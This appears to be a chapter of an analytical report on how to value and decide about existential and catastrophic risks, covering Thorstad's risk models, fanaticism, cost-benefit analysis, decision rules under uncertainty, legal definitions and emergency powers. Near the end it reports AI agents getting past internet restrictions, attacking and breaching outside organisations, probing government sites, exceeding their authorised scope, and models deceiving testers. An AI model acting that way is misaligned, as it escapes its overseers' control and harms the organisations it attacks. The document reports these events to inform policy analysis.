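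Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, without affecting later risks. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. If humanity survives, it gets the value of this century plus the expected value of later ones:

*v* + *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*/*r*

The gain is therefore:

*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

The risk *r* cancels out. Halving this century's risk gains half of *v*, the value of one century, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. The first reduction is ten times as large, but the future it protects is only a tenth as valuable. Even eliminating this century's risk gains no more than *v*.

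Reducing the risk by a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the starting risk is higher. If the starting risk is *r*, cutting it by 0.1 percentage points gains 0.001*v*/*r*, which is 0.5*v* when *r* is 0.2% and 0.005*v* when *r* is 20%.

The model also gives an estimate of *F* if we assume that ten billion people are born in each later century. At a constant risk of 20% per century, the expected number of later centuries is four if humanity survives this one, so *F* is 40 billion. That is only just above the 32 billion that programme A needed to match B. A would save 4.8 million expected lives and B 4 million, assuming that all collapses end in recovery. At a constant risk of 0.1%, *F* would be about 10 trillion and A would save about a billion expected lives.

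### What if later centuries become safer?

An action that lowered the risk in every century would do more good than one that affected only this century. If the risk fell by a fraction *f* for good, the gain would be the difference between the values of the future at the two levels of risk:

*v*/((1 − *f*)*r*) − *v*/*r* = (*v*/*r*) × *f*/(1 − *f*)

If the risk starts at 20%, a permanent 10% cut gains about 0.56*v*, compared with 0.1*v* for a cut that lasts one century. A permanent 90% cut gains 45*v*. These gains are large, but Thorstad doubts they are astronomical, and he knows of no proposal that would permanently eliminate the risk. It is also hard to see how an institution founded today could keep risks down for a million years.

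Future centuries might also be more valuable than this one, because there could be more people and their lives could be better. If a century's value grew in proportion to its distance from the present, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would gain 0.5*v* if the risk were a constant 20% per century, and 50*v* if it were 0.2%.

Thorstad thinks a better reply is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which he associates with Carl Sagan. It holds that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and will be much safer if it survives. Suppose that the risk is *r* for *N* centuries and *s* afterwards. The gain from cutting this century's risk is then:

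*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *fr*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹ × *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*

The first term is the gain during the dangerous period, which cannot exceed *v*. The second term is the extra chance of surviving this century, multiplied by the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries and by the value of the safe future. The table shows the gain from cutting a 20% risk this century by a tenth.

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
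| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 26.9*v* | 0.1*v* |

(The text of a draft of Thorstad's paper gives 160 centuries for a two-century danger followed by a 0.1% risk, but his formula and table both give 16.)

So the danger has to end soon, and the later risk has to be very low. Thorstad compares a long period of danger to having a 20% chance of dying every day for a year. Someone facing those odds is very unlikely to survive the year, and might do better to enjoy the time left than to spend it on safety.

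He finds the usual reasons for expecting safety unconvincing:

- Humanity might become wiser or more united. But a world government would represent only 20 times as many people as a country with 5% of the world's population, and only about six times as many as China or India. Thorstad concludes that unity could make reducing existential risk at most 20 times as important to the government in charge, well short of what the hypothesis needs.
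- Richer societies might spend more on safety, as Leopold Aschenbrenner argues using an economic model. In the model, consumption drives the risk, whereas people who fear AI or engineered diseases mostly blame new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system for deflecting asteroids could send one towards the Earth.
- People might settle other planets. That would protect them from asteroids, but Ord puts all natural existential risk over the next century at 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for existential risk from all sources. A small colony on Mars would do little against a hostile AI or a deliberately spread disease.

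Thorstad leaves out the possibility that AI could end the danger by helping a single authority manage other risks. This omission is serious when the threat being assessed is AI, because many people who fear AI also expect that a well-designed system could make later centuries much safer. But such an authority could also make a tyranny permanent, which would be another existential catastrophe.

Uncertainty about future risk weakens his challenge too. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, quotes Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low probability of surviving for a billion years. Suppose that an assessor gives 90% credence to a constant 20% risk and 10% credence to two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01%. The expected gain from a 10% cut this century is:

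0.9 × 0.1*v* + 0.1 × 160*v* ≈ 16*v*

That is about 160 times the gain under constant risk, even though the assessor thinks constant risk is much more likely. Thorstad is right that a high risk today does not by itself make prevention astronomically valuable. But an assessor would need to be very confident that humanity will never become safe to conclude that prevention isn't astronomically valuable, and Thorstad's arguments don't justify that much confidence.

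### Tiny probabilities of vast value

In that calculation, a hypothesis with only 10% credence supplies almost all the value. Bostrom takes the same reasoning much further. He supposes a 1% chance that the future could contain 10⁵² lives, most of them as software minds, and a reduction in existential risk of one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰. The expected gain is:

10⁻²⁰ × 0.01 × 10⁵² = 10³⁰ lives

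Bostrom describes the result as a hundred billion times the value of a billion lives. That equals 10²⁰ lives, which is ten billion times too low. Even this lower figure implies that people should choose the tiny reduction in risk over saving a billion lives for certain.

Critics call it "fanaticism" to let a tiny probability of enormous value decide everything. They object partly because nobody could show that a project lowers existential risk by 10⁻²⁰ rather than raising it by the same amount, for example by drawing a terrorist's attention to a weapon. If help and harm are equally plausible, the argument for the project fails Hansson's test of alternative effects.

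Fanaticism would still seem wrong even if the probability were known exactly. However many people a government could save for certain, someone could always describe a future so large that a negligible chance of securing it had a higher expected value, so money would go to whoever described the largest future.

A simple response is to ignore any probability below a threshold, such as one in a billion. But a thousand separate causes of extinction, each with a probability just under one in a billion, add up to nearly one in a million, so someone who ignored each of them would ignore a total risk far above the threshold. Another response is to cap the total value a future can have, so that each further life adds less and less. But then saving a billion people could be worth almost nothing if enough people already existed elsewhere.

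Every response has some odd results, but an assessor can still check whether a ranking depends on extremely small probabilities. Programme A's reduction of 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000, is small but not absurd. If A costs $1 billion, a $1,000 donation reduces the risk of extinction by about 1 in 10 billion. That isn't a reason to ignore the donation, because a taxpayer's share of a sea wall is also tiny, and the wall may still be a good idea. An assessor has more reason to be suspicious when no evidence could distinguish even the whole project's effect from zero.

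### Counting only present people

Shulman and Thornley avoid most of these problems by arguing from the interests of people now alive. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They use Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to derive a 17% risk of such a catastrophe over the next century, or 1.85% over a decade. An American's risk of dying in one during that decade is about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

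They propose spending less than $400 billion over ten years on measures such as better protective equipment, monitoring waste water for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They assume that this would cut the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, and calculate the benefit to the United States:

1. Each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 points, since a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population. Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 expected lives.
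2. The American transport department's lowest value for saving one expected life is $7 million, so the benefit is about $1.27 trillion.
3. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years and the government discounts it at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

About 80% of this, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive, so the benefit exceeds the cost even if nobody else counts. With less cautious assumptions, including a reduction of 0.5 points, the estimated benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

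The weakest figure is the 0.1-point reduction. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours and judge whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This makes the claim clearer but provides no evidence for it. The programme would break even with a reduction of about 0.062 points, or a thirtieth of their estimated risk. If the true risk were a tenth as large, the measures would have to remove a third of it to break even.

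Their case for preventing pandemics is much firmer. They cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Cutting the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than their proposed pandemic measures would cost. Such pandemics have occurred about once a century, so this calculation doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented event.

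Shulman and Thornley think the longtermist argument for prevention "overshoots". It implies that if losing future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, governments should impose extreme sacrifices on living people for minute reductions in risk. Governments might have to cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies, and voters would reject that. Shulman and Thornley accept that governments can pay for some refuges if citizens value them. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year.

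They also claim that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much as a longtermist one, because both would include the best measures and later measures would add less. In one of their examples, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people, and such an outbreak has a 10% chance of becoming an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the chance of an outbreak that large, and better monitoring would halve the chance that it becomes a catastrophe. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point of risk, but once the government has paid for one, the other would remove only a quarter of a point.

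This is plausible for measures against the same threat, but it is harder to establish for existential risk as a whole. Refuges might save few people alive today but greatly improve the chance of recovery, and programme A shows that aiming to reduce deaths can lead to different choices from aiming to reduce extinction risk.

### Surviving and flourishing

Both maxipok and cost-benefit analysis focus on avoiding disasters. In *Introducing Better Futures*, part of a series from the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill (2025) argues that improving people's future if they survive is about as important as helping them survive.

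MacAskill illustrates the argument with an 80% chance of survival and a surviving future only 10% as good as the best feasible one. Guaranteeing survival would raise the chance of that future by 20 percentage points, a gain of 2% of the best feasible value (0.2 × 0.1). Making the surviving future as good as possible, with the chance of survival still at 80%, would gain 72% (0.8 × 0.9), or 36 times as much. With a 95% chance of survival and a future only 5% as good as possible, improving the future would gain 361 times as much as guaranteeing survival.

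He also thinks flourishing is more neglected, because most people care more about their own and their families' survival than about whether a good distant future could be far better. But he considers tractability the strongest objection, so he is not confident that flourishing should come first. His suggestions include preventing a few people from concentrating power, giving advanced AI good values that it can reflect on, and improving decisions about space and the rights of digital beings.

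The 36-fold difference is between solving each problem completely, which nobody can do. In the 80% case, closing 1% of the gap between the expected future and the best feasible one would be worth as much as eliminating 36% of the risk of not surviving. An assessor would still need evidence that a particular reform could close even 1% of the gap and that its effects would last. The 10% figure also depends heavily on moral views. Someone who thought a peaceful, prosperous world was already close to the best possible would get a much smaller difference.

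Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) uses a similar idea to argue against maxipok. The rule makes sense if nearly every likely future is either almost worthless or almost as good as possible, because improving the future then means avoiding the worthless ones. But suppose that institutions might soon lock in a future worth 40 out of 100, and that a reform could raise this to 60. If neither future counts as an existential catastrophe, the reform has no value under maxipok.

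A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, an Effective Altruism Forum post summarising the argument, replies that most forms of lock-in with predictable long-term effects would already count as existential catastrophes, because they would leave a future less than 10% as good as the alternative. Whether the reply works depends partly on the threshold used to define an existential catastrophe. An assessor can avoid the dispute by estimating how much each programme would improve the future, instead of counting only futures that fall below the threshold.

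### A programme to end a present injustice

Programme C costs the same as A and B and would free 50,000 people from forced labour that their government tolerates. If freeing one person is worth half as much as saving a life, C is worth 25,000 lives, far fewer than A's 800,000, even when only present people count. C would equal A only if freeing one person were worth as much as saving 16 lives.

A defender of C could dispute these weights, but someone with a rights-based view may reject the scale itself. On that view, each worker has a claim against the government that allows the abuse, and the claim is just as strong even if the money could slightly reduce other people's risks. Programme A lowers each person's risk of death by 1 in 10,000, whereas each worker is certain to remain captive without C. The calculation lets small benefits to billions of people add up to outweigh the workers' freedom.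 Critics object to that addition, so using a more precise number for the workers wouldn't resolve their objection.

Shulman and Thornley cite a case in which the United States Department of Justice estimated how much Americans would pay to prevent rape and noted that the figure justified a regulation to reduce rape in prisons. A critic could welcome the regulation but reject this justification. If the public had cared nothing for prisoners, the same method might have counted against protecting them, even though their right to protection would have been just as strong.

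Governments still need priorities under this view, because inspectors, courts and safe housing all cost money, and a government may face more injustices than it can end at once. People threatened by a disaster have rights too, especially if the government is paying for the dangerous research. One practical solution is to treat ending the forced labour as an obligation, pay for it first, and then rank A and B for the remaining money. A report that put C third in a table of expected lives would hide the moral decision to trade the workers' freedom against other people's safety.

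### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Critics of extinction warnings often say that they draw attention and money away from people AI is already harming. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this claim in three online experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 people, most in the United States and the rest in the United Kingdom.

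Participants read five headlines, with short introductory texts, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. For consistency, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Some also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

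People in the third experiment thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, than existential ones. Reading about existential risks made people in the first and third experiments think AI was more able to cause an existential disaster. It did not consistently make people less worried about immediate harms. In the second experiment, the rated impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (*p* = 0.051). In the third and largest experiment, there was no significant change.

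This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make the public stop caring about present harms. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of years of such coverage, and no evidence about how governments and foundations divide their money. A minister could remain worried about biased decisions on welfare benefits and still move the only team investigating them to work on extinction risks.

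In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examine critics' claims that extinction warnings increase hype and investment, let technology executives dominate policy debates, and focus companies and politicians on future systems. They accept that investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but find no evidence that the warnings caused this. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since its success could have increased both investment and fear. They also argue that more investment could pay for work on both present and future harms.

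There may be a better argument for talking about present harms, even for people who mainly fear extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that public concern about AI rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health, and that messages about extinction have not led to sustained public action. They work for campaign and policy groups, so they have an interest in finding effective messages. Their results are about how to persuade people, and a threat that is hard to campaign about could still be the most important to reduce.

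An assessor could test the distraction claim by comparing the budgets, staff and legislative time that organisations gave to present harms before and after they began work on extinction risks. If an organisation's total budget grew, the new work might have taken nothing from the old. The critics would have a much stronger case if the total stayed the same and investigations of unfair profiling fell.

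## Choosing a course of action when the evidence is incomplete

Suppose biologists have made a microbe that eats plastic, and a government must decide whether to release it at sea. It may be safe, or it may kill the plankton that fish depend on and cause a worldwide famine. The government can release it now, delay for five years of trials in sealed tanks, or ban it. The table gives invented payoffs in billions of dollars, including a value for lives.

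| Option | Microbe is safe | Microbe is catastrophic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proceed | 100 | −10,000 |
| Delay | 60 | −50 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 |

If the microbe is safe, delaying is worse than proceeding because the sea stays dirty for longer. If it is dangerous, the trials reveal this and the government loses only the cost of the trials.

### Three rules, three answers

Let *p* be the probability that the microbe is catastrophic. The expected values are:

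proceed: 100(1 − *p*) − 10,000*p* = 100 − 10,100*p*

delay: 60(1 − *p*) − 50*p* = 60 − 110*p*

ban: 0

Proceeding is best if *p* is below about 0.4%, delay is best between 0.4% and about 55%, and a ban is best above that. The rule assumes that the government has a probability worth using and that gains to some people can make up for losses to others. It is least useful when forecasts fall on both sides of a threshold. If AI had these payoffs, for example, proceeding would be best under the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of extinction risk, but delay would be best under the AI experts' 3% estimate.

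Maximin compares only the worst outcome of each option, so it needs no probabilities. The ban's worst outcome is 0, compared with −10,000 and −50 for the other options, so the government chooses the ban. But it would make the same choice even if a delayed release of a safe microbe were worth a million instead of 60.

Under minimax regret, the government chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret here means the gap between an option's payoff and the best payoff available in the same circumstances. (It doesn't show whether the decision was reasonable at the time, which is what Hansson's hypothetical retrospection examines.)

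| Option | Regret if safe | Regret if catastrophic | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proceed | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Delay | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Ban | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The government therefore chooses delay. Unlike maximin, this rule accounts for missed benefits, but adding an option that nobody wants can change the result. Suppose the government could also build defences against the microbe, which would lose 200 if the microbe were safe and earn 80 if it were dangerous, perhaps because other countries would buy them. The largest regret from delay would rise to 130, while the ban's would stay at 100 and the defences' would be 300. The government would then switch from delay to a ban, even though it has no intention of funding the defences.

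Someone with no idea of the probabilities might apply the principle of insufficient reason and treat both columns as equally likely. Delay would then have an expected value of 5, just ahead of a ban. But suppose the government split "catastrophic" into two possibilities, one in which the microbe kills plankton and one in which it kills fish directly, and gave each of the three columns a probability of one third. Delay would then have an expected value of about −13, and the ban would be the better choice, even though nothing about the microbe had changed. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls the principle essentially arbitrary.

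### When to guard against the worst case

Cost-benefit analysis has been central to American rule-making since 1981. According to Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022), it does not properly account for harms whose probability nobody can estimate with reasonable confidence, and decision science has no agreed way to deal with uncertain catastrophes. Economists call this lack of usable probabilities Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight.

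The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) that it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible. His reasons are that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses, that politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and that uncertainty differs from risk. The first reason supports calculating expected value properly, so the principle is not simply maximin. In his later article *Maximin*, Sunstein says that eliminating the worst case is generally a bad aim for regulators because it is likely to reduce well-being.

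His 2024 article builds on the philosophers John Rawls and Stephen Gardiner. On their account, maximin is reasonable when nobody can assign probabilities, the person choosing cares little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could have unacceptable results. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. He gives the example of two options, one that brings either $100 or a bullet and another that brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Most people would give up the chance of an extra $50 to avoid the risk of the bullet.

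Gardiner thought that climate change and genetically modified crops met these conditions. Sunstein replies that nations following maximin on climate change would immediately spend vast sums, probably raising energy prices, unemployment and poverty. He therefore finds it implausible that they care little about what they would give up. He also thinks the example of modified crops now looks badly out of date. That should worry anyone applying the rule to a new technology, because the people who chose the example thought it was obvious.

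Sunstein suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people lose by avoiding it. In the microbe example, a government that delays instead of proceeding gives up 40 to cut its possible loss from 10,000 to 50, which seems worthwhile. A government that bans the microbe instead of delaying gives up another 60 to avoid a possible loss of 50. His approach therefore favours delay over the ban that maximin requires.

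Some economists deny that Knightian uncertainty exists, arguing that people's choices reveal the probabilities they assign. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from his two Labradors' choices about cars and strangers, but the dogs can still be uncertain. His reply is fair, because a probability inferred from behaviour need not rest on any evidence.

He concedes that total ignorance is rare, and that experts can often give a range. If they agree that *p* is between 1% and 10%, delay has the highest expected value throughout that range, so the government doesn't need a more precise figure. Sunstein calls this break-even analysis. In his example, a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, so regulators can adopt it without knowing the exact benefits.

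A harder problem for maximin is that there may be many possible catastrophes. Sunstein imagines a society that faces up to 1,000 catastrophes of unknown probability, along with other serious harms, some of them 90% likely. If it spent heavily on preventing even one of the catastrophes, it might have nothing left for the almost certain harms. He nevertheless concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and that if people take too many precautions, "so be it". This is hard to reconcile with his own warning that precautions can deprive people of "miracles", such as cures that a new technology might have brought.

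### Looking for an option that holds up

The case for delay depends on the trials detecting the danger. If they missed a dangerous microbe 10% of the time, the average payoff of delay in the catastrophic column would be −1,045 (0.9 × −50 + 0.1 × −10,000), and minimax regret would favour a ban. It would still favour a ban if the trials missed a dangerous microbe only 0.6% of the time.

Robust decision-making is a method for finding weaknesses of this kind. Lempert, Popper and Bankes of RAND set out an early version in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts test each option in many plausible futures, look for the conditions in which it does badly, and then try to improve it. A real study might use thousands of futures, but six are enough to show how the method works for the microbe. The table gives expected values, rounded to the nearest billion.

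| Probability of catastrophe | Proceed | Delay, trials always find the danger | Delay, trials miss it 10% of the time | Ban |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 90 | 60 | 59 | 0 |
| 1% | −1 | 59 | 49 | 0 |
| 10% | −910 | 49 | −51 | 0 |

Delay is never more than about 50 behind the best option, whereas a ban can be 90 behind and proceeding more than 950. Delay does worst when a catastrophe is fairly likely and the trials are unreliable. The government could check the trials' reliability by including microbes already known to be harmful in the first year. If *p* might be as high as 10%, delay is better than a ban only if the trials miss fewer than about 5% of dangerous microbes, so the plan could require a ban if they miss more.

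Analysts still have to choose which futures to test. If they had included a 50% chance of catastrophe, delay with the less reliable trials would have lost nearly 500. A government that calls an option robust because it does well in most of the futures tested implicitly treats those futures as about equally likely.

### How official definitions choose a framing

Someone also has to decide what belongs in the column headed "catastrophic". Legislators and officials often do so before any assessor starts work.

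The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which the United States Congress passed in December 2022 as part of a defence bill, uses the survival and civilization framings. It defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would cause human extinction, and global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would significantly harm or set back human civilization worldwide. It requires expert estimates for the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences where feasible and credible. Under these definitions, a permanent tyranny with no deaths is not an existential risk, and it counts as a global catastrophe only if officials decide that it sets civilization back. Harms that would begin after 30 years fall outside the estimates.

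RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis and colleagues, 2024) was written in response to the Act. It covers AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, severe climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. An assessor must rely much more on judgement for AI than for asteroids. The assessment treats AI partly as something that could worsen other threats, such as nuclear war and pandemics, but it also mentions human disempowerment, which the Act never names. An assessor can therefore include a harm that isn't in the Act, but the Act doesn't require the next assessor to include it.

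Each entry in Britain's National Risk Register gives emergency planners a "reasonable worst case", the worst plausible version of an event once officials have discounted highly unlikely ones. For a pandemic, the 2023 edition assumed that half the population would fall ill and up to 840,000 people would die. Planners can use such a scenario to decide how many hospital beds and vaccines they might need. The register is a poor guide to extinction, because officials usually discount the versions of an event that could kill everyone. Its highest band for deaths also starts at just over 1,000, so 840,000 deaths and the loss of the whole population would get the same score for deaths.

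The register also covers only a short period, two years for malicious acts and five for most other risks. If the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 were spread evenly over the intervening years, the chance in any five years would be about 0.02%, a tenth of the upper limit of the register's lowest likelihood band. The 2023 edition classed AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge rather than an emergency, and the government published a separate analysis of such risks in 2025. A slow loss of public influence over government might fit in that analysis, but it does not fit in the register, whose scenarios begin on a particular day.

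California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, has a much lower threshold. It counts a risk as catastrophic if a developer's model could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of conduct:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
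- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading its developer's or user's control.

A company can investigate such risks by testing what its models can do, without estimating the probability of human extinction. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* gives several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order as examples of catastrophe, but the other definition could include an event that kills 51 people. Someone comparing "catastrophic risks" under the two definitions could therefore be comparing 51 deaths with 5 million.

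SB 53's low threshold doesn't make it broader in every respect. A thousand incidents that killed 20 people each would not meet it, and neither would a gradual loss of control that killed nobody. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists four systemic risks, according to the same paper: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Manipulation could consist of millions of small acts, so the European list could more easily cover a slow harm. Both texts would still provide little basis for objecting to a comfortable society that had consented to losing control of its government.

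### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe the problem of timing as an "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain new abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Their report doesn't recommend specific policies, so governments have to decide for themselves when to act.

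The evidence can change within a year. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that a number of concerns "were only theoretical until this year". By then, some advanced models had shown early signs of deception, cheating and situational awareness, which includes recognising when they are being tested. Recognising tests makes waiting for their results less safe, because a model that behaves well only during tests could pass them and still be dangerous.

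*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that demanding a lot of evidence before regulating can prevent good regulation. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies delayed controls for decades by insisting that the science was unsettled. AI companies control much of the information about their systems and can choose what to publish. Researchers find it easier to study harms that are already happening and simple to measure, so the published evidence may neglect unprecedented or diffuse ones. The paper therefore argues that governments should start with rules that help people find and study risks, such as requirements to document systems and give outside researchers access.

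The comparison with tobacco is limited when applied to human extinction, because cigarette companies were disputing evidence that smoking had already killed many people, and there are no past human extinctions for a company to hide evidence of. It is more persuasive when applied to documented behaviour, such as models that deceive their testers, since a company might learn of this long before the public does.

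*Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora, Chayes and colleagues, 2025) argues that policy should rest on evidence and that governments should help produce it. Its proposals include better testing before release, more disclosure of companies' safety practices, monitoring of harms after release, and legal protection for outsiders who look for flaws in good faith. Arvind Narayanan, one of the co-authors, thinks that forecasts of extinction are too unreliable for policy, so a government can evidently accept these proposals even if it rejects every published probability of extinction.

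The two articles recommend many of the same measures, even though one criticises "evidence-based policy" and the other calls for it. The main difference is that Casper and his co-authors are more concerned that companies and governments will use missing evidence as an excuse, while Bommasani's group gives more attention to how scientists can find out which measures work.

Their common ground is a good basis for early action. Disclosure rules cost little compared with halting an industry, so the reasoning behind the action threshold implies that they need much less evidence of danger. They also make delay more valuable, since a pause in which nobody learns anything only postpones the same decision. But disclosure won't stop a dangerous system by itself, so a government that requires it still has to say in advance what findings would justify a restriction.

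### The AI companies' pauses of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, several companies chose to delay. The table lists the event that preceded each step separately from the wider fear that people connect with it. The dates and events come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and reports by Axios, Anadolu Agency, Press Trust of India and Reuters.

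| Step | Preceding event | Wider fear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August: OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July | Agents that cooperate against human control |
| August: Anthropic announced that it had halted external hacking tests and paused riskier training environments for several weeks | Its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests | Large-scale cyberattacks by AI |
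| September: OpenAI paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent in training got past internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot | Systems that nobody can contain |
| September: OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | The same |

Each of these events is evidence that a particular barrier was weaker than its builders thought, but none came close to causing extinction, and an agent that contacts a chatbot may harm nobody. A weak barrier can still be a good reason to stop, as it was for the engineers who warned about the *Challenger*'s seals. But a company's pause is not further evidence for the wider fear, because the pause was a response to the agent's escape, and citing both as signs of danger counts the escape twice.

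It also matters which event led to a pause. Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI's September pause was triggered by the agent that evaded internet restrictions on 20 September. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. If the first account is complete, better network filtering might be enough to justify resuming. The second suggests a broader problem with what the agents try to do, which better filtering would not solve.

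OpenAI said that it would resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards. This is better than a pause that ends after two weeks regardless of what anyone has learned. But outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI is confident, and the company making that judgment loses money while training is paused.

A company that pauses alone may not reduce the danger much either. If a rival would release the same microbe anyway, a company that delayed could suffer the full loss of 10,000 and also miss the profit. Semafor reported in February that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer do so if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should coordinate the pace of development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Coordination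 would make delay more effective, but it would also help a few companies agree on terms that suited them.

### When the precaution becomes the danger

Governments, unlike companies, can suspend ordinary law. Cremer and Kemp use the term "stomp reflex" for rulers' tendency to respond to a disaster by extending their own authority. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the act came to underpin much of the country's surveillance network. Emergency powers also helped end the Roman Republic and Germany's Weimar Republic. Larger threats seem to justify stronger powers, and the threat of extinction would seem to justify the strongest.

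Nuclear weapons are the best precedent for how a democracy responds to a threat of this size. The United States gave the president sole authority to launch them. Richard Nixon once boasted that he could pick up a telephone and "in twenty-five minutes seventy million people" would be dead. The government also built up unprecedented military secrecy. Cremer and Kemp think this secrecy did little to stop nuclear weapons from spreading but weakened democratic control of the armed forces.

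They cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where the executive had used more emergency provisions, even after the researchers allowed for the size and severity of the disaster. This is a warning sign, but governments may invoke more powers when they can already see a response failing. Their historical examples are also cases where things went wrong. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 expired after two years, as the Act required, which suggests that writing an expiry date into the law helps emergency powers end on time.

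Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" raises an extreme form of the problem. If someone discovered a technology that let any small group destroy civilization with cheap materials, ordinary policing would fail, since a single undetected attempt would be enough. Bostrom argued in 2019 that stopping every attempt could require worldwide surveillance in real time, and that in some scenarios the surveillance would have to be in place before the technology existed. He imagined everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, monitored by officials who could send in the police.

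The argument is sound if the technology really is that cheap and nobody can block or delay it. Cremer and Kemp dispute those conditions. They see little evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States, and point out that armed forces and large technology firms, which develop many of the dangerous technologies, would also run the surveillance. They would rather stop some technologies from being developed, and cite the 1976 treaty against the hostile use of weather modification, which seems to have curtailed research. That example is encouraging, but the treaty was fairly easy to accept because weather modification was unreliable and few armies had much use for it.

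An assessor can compare the risk of extinction with the risk of permanent tyranny. Suppose that a surveillance system would halve a 1% risk of extinction but had a 0.6% chance of leading to a permanent tyranny as bad as extinction. The total risk of these two outcomes would rise from 1% to 1.1%. An assessor using a survival framing would count only the fall from 1% to 0.5% and recommend the system.

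Calling a danger a security problem has some immediate effects. Scholars of international relations use "securitisation" to mean moving an issue out of ordinary politics by presenting it as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, examine political scientist Nathan Sears's proposal to apply this logic to humanity as a whole. They object that a threat is usually direct and close, such as an army at the border, whereas a risk may be only a condition that makes future harm possible. Almost any laboratory or website could be such a condition, so security measures against risks could spread without limit.

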